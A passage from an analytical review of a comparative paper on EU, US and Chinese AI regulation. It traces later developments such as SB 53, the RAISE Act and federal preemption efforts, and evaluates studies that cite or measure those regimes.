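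This complicates the paper's description of SB 1047 as arguably the most stringent AI regulation. For Llama 3.1, it would have been the least strict of the three. Its requirements were demanding, but they may not have applied to any developer when Chun and Elkins wrote, since training runs probably didn't reach its threshold until 2025.

### The end of the executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Chun and Elkins explain that the White House acted first on AI because it could respond faster and more coherently than Congress, but they do not mention that the next president can undo an order simply by signing another. Their claim that the order was the core of American AI policy has therefore held up worst. The AI Act is still law even though officials had to postpone it, while the "more immediately actionable" American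 strategy was revoked within fifteen months of its signing.

The joint overview did describe the American framework as less settled than the other two. But it described pressure for more centralised, restrictive and punitive rules, and federal policy moved in the opposite direction.

The method of working through existing agencies has lasted better. Agencies had already finished many of their tasks, and the Trump administration kept the requirement that they appoint chief AI officers. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name reflects a greater emphasis on competitiveness, but the center stayed in NIST and continued to test models and work with companies on a voluntary basis. Presidents have also continued to act by executive order while Congress debates, as Chun and Elkins described.

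### The states go ahead

Their expectation about the states has proved the most accurate. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires developers of the largest models to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement or compulsory yearly audits, but it keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold and reserves the heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Since Newsom accepted that threshold the second time, the burden of the first bill's duties probably influenced his veto more than he indicated in his veto message.

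New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, the same limit as in SB 1047. By June 2026 Illinois had also passed a frontier model bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to.

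Chun and Elkins would have had a stronger case for state action if they had discussed Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and was already law when they wrote. Its later history is less encouraging for the states. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a milder law based on notifying people. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law from the start, and the state had already delayed it.

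### Can Washington override the states?

Chun and Elkins note that the Constitution puts federal law above state law. They add that California's rules can still spread across the country, as its car emission standards have, because so much of the industry is there. Since 2025, the main dispute in American AI policy has been over preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

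In summer 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a moratorium that, according to the Institute for Law & AI, would have overridden all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language that November.

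Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Trump then turned to executive action. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

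None of these is a statute. An executive order can direct federal agencies and withhold some money, but it cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this point at each step. A court could still accept one of the government's arguments that existing federal law overrides particular state rules.

In June 2026, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would impose duties on frontier developers and, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), override state laws for three years. Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national ones. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER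 Act. Its requirements, which vary with the size of the developer, include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Much of SB 1047 has therefore reappeared in a federal bill, as Chun and Elkins expected it might, but it has not yet become federal law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

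Congress had still not passed a preemption statute at the start of December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, and the dispute is now over what kind of preemption to adopt. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Broadband Breakfast reports, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but might lose it under the original wording. A floor would preserve most of the divided system that Chun and Elkins described, while adding a federal minimum.

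## Does the paper propose any policy, and how has it been used?

Chun and colleagues don't list recommendations. In their conclusion, they describe the three regimes, report what critics say about each, and predict that trade tensions between the United States and China will keep the rules changing. But they reveal some preferences in the paper, and they have argued for particular policies in other work.

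### Preferences in the comparison

Elkins and her co-authors most clearly favor international cooperation. Their joint introduction lists problems that cross borders, such as biased systems, surveillance states and AI-generated disinformation, citing a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body. They add that autonomous weapons and public security "underscore the importance of international cooperation", but they don't say what governments should agree on. Their most concrete example is a July 2024 meeting between the US AI Safety Institute and the EU's AI Office, which ended with plans for more cooperation. Their conclusion describes tariffs, export bans and sanctions as strengthening the case for faster innovation and technological independence. They don't discuss how a government should pursue cooperation amid the rivalry they expect.

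Chun and Elkins argue for working through existing agencies, so they also seem to favor using the experts a government already has. Schroeder de Witt shows no sign of sharing this preference, and describes the EU's new AI Office as a central pool of expertise for member states.

The paper says that the debate over SB 1047 "could lead to more nuanced and effective AI regulation", but this hope appears in only one of what look like two drafts of the same paragraph. That draft says the debate will "undoubtedly" influence future rules, while the other says it will "likely" do so. Neither explains what more nuanced rules would contain. Nearby, Chun and Elkins credit the bill with highlighting "the need for proactive safety measures", which suggests that they want some safety duties for developers, though it doesn't show that they supported this bill.

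Chun and Elkins also report views that they attribute to others. They write that "many argue" a federal framework would work better than state laws, and that "some argue" strict European rules deter investment. They present the division of authority as a strength of the American system, so they are not advocating a single federal law.

### Open models and public computing

Before they wrote the comparison, all three authors had taken a position on open models in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), a 24-author paper led by Francisco Eiras, Aleksandar Petrov and Bertie Vidgen. Eiras and colleagues classify 40 language models by how open they are and argue that developers should keep releasing models openly, with precautions. They worry that the regulation some large AI companies were calling for would damage open-source development.

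Schroeder de Witt cites this work when introducing the AI Act's measures on open-source software. But Elkins and co-authors never directly compare how the three regimes treat open models, although a model like Llama 3.1 faces very different duties under each. They could have judged those differences by the standard in the position paper, but they don't.

Elkins has since argued that releasing models is not enough. *If open source is to win, it must go public*, written with Tan, Vincent, Sahlgren, Low, Pham, Pyysalo and Jitsev, was accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It argues that a downloadable model is of limited use to people who can't afford the computers to run it or the staff to adapt and oversee it. It also argues that public institutions should provide these, since only a few companies can now supply them at scale.

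Public computing can support innovation without loosening any rule, which is relevant to a recurring concern in the comparison that safety rules slow innovation. Besides duties for developers, SB 1047 included a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Chun and Elkins describe approvingly as a commitment to public infrastructure. California revived the plan in SB 53. Chun and Elkins do not draw the general lesson, but their example suggests that a government can regulate the largest developers strictly while giving generous support to everyone else.

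According to Kenyon College, Elkins also took part in a Meta-run research community on open AI from 2023 to 2026. Meta releases open-weight models and opposed SB 1047. This is relevant background, though it doesn't make the argument for open models wrong.

### Auditing how models reason

In *Informed AI Regulation* (2024), Chun and Elkins tested the moral reasoning of eight leading commercial and open-source language models. They gave the models ethical dilemmas in which the details might or might not justify departing from a general principle, then compared the models' decisions and the values behind them. Only GPT-4 consistently showed a sophisticated ethical framework. The models leaned towards particular cultures' norms, and many showed authoritarian tendencies. Chun and Elkins propose using audits like this one in AI safety and regulation.

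The comparison does not cite this audit, though it would have been useful there. SB 1047's auditors would have checked whether a developer complied with the bill, not how a model reasons. An ethics audit could fill part of that gap, but regulators would first have to decide which answers count as good. The EU, China and the United States would probably choose different standards, and the cultural bias that Chun and Elkins found makes the choice harder to avoid. A model may also answer differently when the same dilemma is reworded, which could make an audit less reliable. Chun and Elkins examined this problem in two further audits in 2026, one on how wording affects ethical decisions and one on how models handle negation.

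Elkins also sent three public comments to NIST in 2026, as leader of the Modern Language Association's team. Kenyon College lists their subjects as the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using other software), a framework for benchmarking AI, and ways to identify agents and authorise what they do. The comment on security introduced the concept of "interpretive tractability", which the college's list does not define. The comparison does not cover agents, so these comments extend Elkins's work to a problem that the 2024 laws were not written for. They also put into practice Chun and Elkins's preference for relying on existing expert agencies, since NIST is one of them.

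The three authors have written about governance together again in "The AI Governance Trilemma", which the college lists as under review in 2026. A trilemma is usually a set of three goals of which only two can be achieved at once. Neither the comparison, whose three contrasts are pairs of opposites, nor other authors' trilemmas are a reliable guide to the goals meant here.

### Citations of the comparison

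Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) cite the comparison in *Who Governs the Machine?*, which proposes a way for companies to manage the accounts and credentials that AI agents use. They credit the comparison with "rigorous comparative analysis" of how regulatory philosophies differ. They attribute a stronger finding, that the three frameworks have "genuinely incompatible internal logics", to a different paper, by Perboli, Simionato and Pratali. But they also cite the comparison as one source for one of their main claims, that incompatible philosophies create conflicts for every global organisation that deploys AI.

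The comparison doesn't support that claim. Chun describes China as a hybrid of the European and American approaches, which would be hard if the two were incompatible. Chun and Elkins also note that American companies sometimes adopt European data protection rules and Chinese cybersecurity rules to do business in those markets. This suggests following several sets of rules is often expensive but possible.

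Kurtz and Krawiecka's table shows less conflict than their claim suggests. They rate conflict as low in two of the six areas, moderate in two and high in two. One of the high ratings concerns China's requirement that some companies file details of their algorithms with the government, which they consider incompatible with protecting trade secrets in Europe and America. Filing these details is a serious commercial risk, but trade secret law mainly stops other people from taking a company's secrets and does not usually forbid the company to disclose them.

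Prabhakar and colleagues describe the comparison more accurately, citing it among legal studies whose "usual purpose is to organize legal difference" rather than to give other researchers a procedure for scoring the same laws. That purpose also helps explain why the comparison makes no recommendations, since showing that two governments regulate differently does not show which of them does it better.

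### Measuring the language of the laws

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) also argue that the three regimes are incompatible, but they use a method that others can check. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each jurisdiction, they built a network linking terms that appear within 15 words of each other.

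| | EU | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term with the most links | high risk | risk | *anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms best connected to other central terms | conformity assessment, notified body | education, employment | generated content, labelling |
| Terms most closely tied to safety | health, security | robustness, reliability | stability, testing |

The European and American results fit the comparison well. The European results include notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some products before sale, and the American results include education and employment, which existing agencies already oversee. China fits less well as a midpoint between the two. A midpoint should resemble both, but the Chinese texts centre on content and social stability, which is closer to Bradford's idea of a separate, state-driven model.

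The evidence behind the last row varies a lot in strength. Guo and Zhang measure how closely two words are tied with a standard score, normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of 15-word windows that contain a word, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they never appear apart. In the European texts, "safety" appears in 1,626 windows, "health" in 975, and both in 715. The published scores imply about 7,400 windows, so we would expect both words in about 210 of them by chance. The resulting score of 0.517 is based on a large amount of text.

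The American score of 0.383 for "safety" and "robustness" is based on very little text. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". If the window moves one word at a time, as the counts suggest, a single mention of a word produces 15 windows. "Reliability" also appears in 15. The finding that American policy treats safety as an engineering property therefore seems to rest on one mention each of "robustness" and "reliability", perhaps in the same sentence. The Chinese result has a different weakness. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so some of the merging of the two that Guo and Zhang find in Chinese policy comes from the language itself.

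Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers use the same words for fundamentally different objects, which they call "structural incommensurability". On this view, the cooperation that Chun and colleagues hope for fails even when governments want it, because they have no common object to regulate. This seems too strong. The AI Act and Executive Order 14110 singled out models by the computation used to train them, and Prabhakar and colleagues report that South Korea now uses a threshold of 10^26 operations in its law. Governments that set different thresholds for the same quantity disagree about a number, which they can negotiate.

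### Scoring whole sets of rules

Prabhakar and colleagues offer a more direct way to move from describing rules to judging them. Their framework has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, people's rights, and social and economic effects. Evaluators divide each criterion into parts and score each part from 1 to 5. A 1 means a documented search found no relevant provision, and a 5 means the provision is detailed and complete. If evaluators can't tell from the search whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" instead of assuming it is absent. When two people score the same rules, they work separately and report how far they agreed before discussing their differences.

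Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored any jurisdiction in full. In their one worked example, on legal force, the EU's and South Korea's AI laws would each get a 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework a 2. They stress that Singapore's framework may still describe good practice more clearly than a binding law does.

The overall score depends heavily on how they group the criteria. Each category counts for 20%, split equally among its criteria. Enforceability is one of six in its category, so it counts for 3.3%, while privacy is one of four and counts for 5%. A government that went from no enforcement provisions (a score of 1) to complete ones (a score of 5) would raise its overall score by only:

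4 × 0.20 × 1/6 ≈ 0.13 points

That is very little for something that largely decides whether the other rules matter. Prabhakar and colleagues reduce the problem by telling readers to start with the category results and by letting researchers declare other weights in advance.

The framework would miss some of what Chun and colleagues found most important if it were applied to the three regimes. By default it leaves out state law, so it would not cover the rules for frontier developers in California and New York. China would get credit for strict written requirements even if officials rarely apply them to small firms. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that a well-drafted law can score highly despite weak enforcement.

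### From comparison to recommendation

A government could not choose which rules to adopt from the scores alone, even if it had a complete set. It would also need to decide how much innovation to give up for a given reduction in risk, which is a question of values, and it would need evidence of what the rules do in practice. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest comparing the scores with enforcement actions, compliance records and incident data, but they note that showing a policy caused an outcome requires long-term data and a different research design.

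The EU, China and the United States are poorly suited to such a design because they differ in so much besides their AI laws. California and New York would make a better test, because they set different deadlines for reporting a serious incident and many of the same frontier developers will have to report to both. Once both laws have been in force for a while, researchers could check whether New York's faster reports help officials act sooner or simply contain less information. The result could support a specific recommendation about reporting deadlines.
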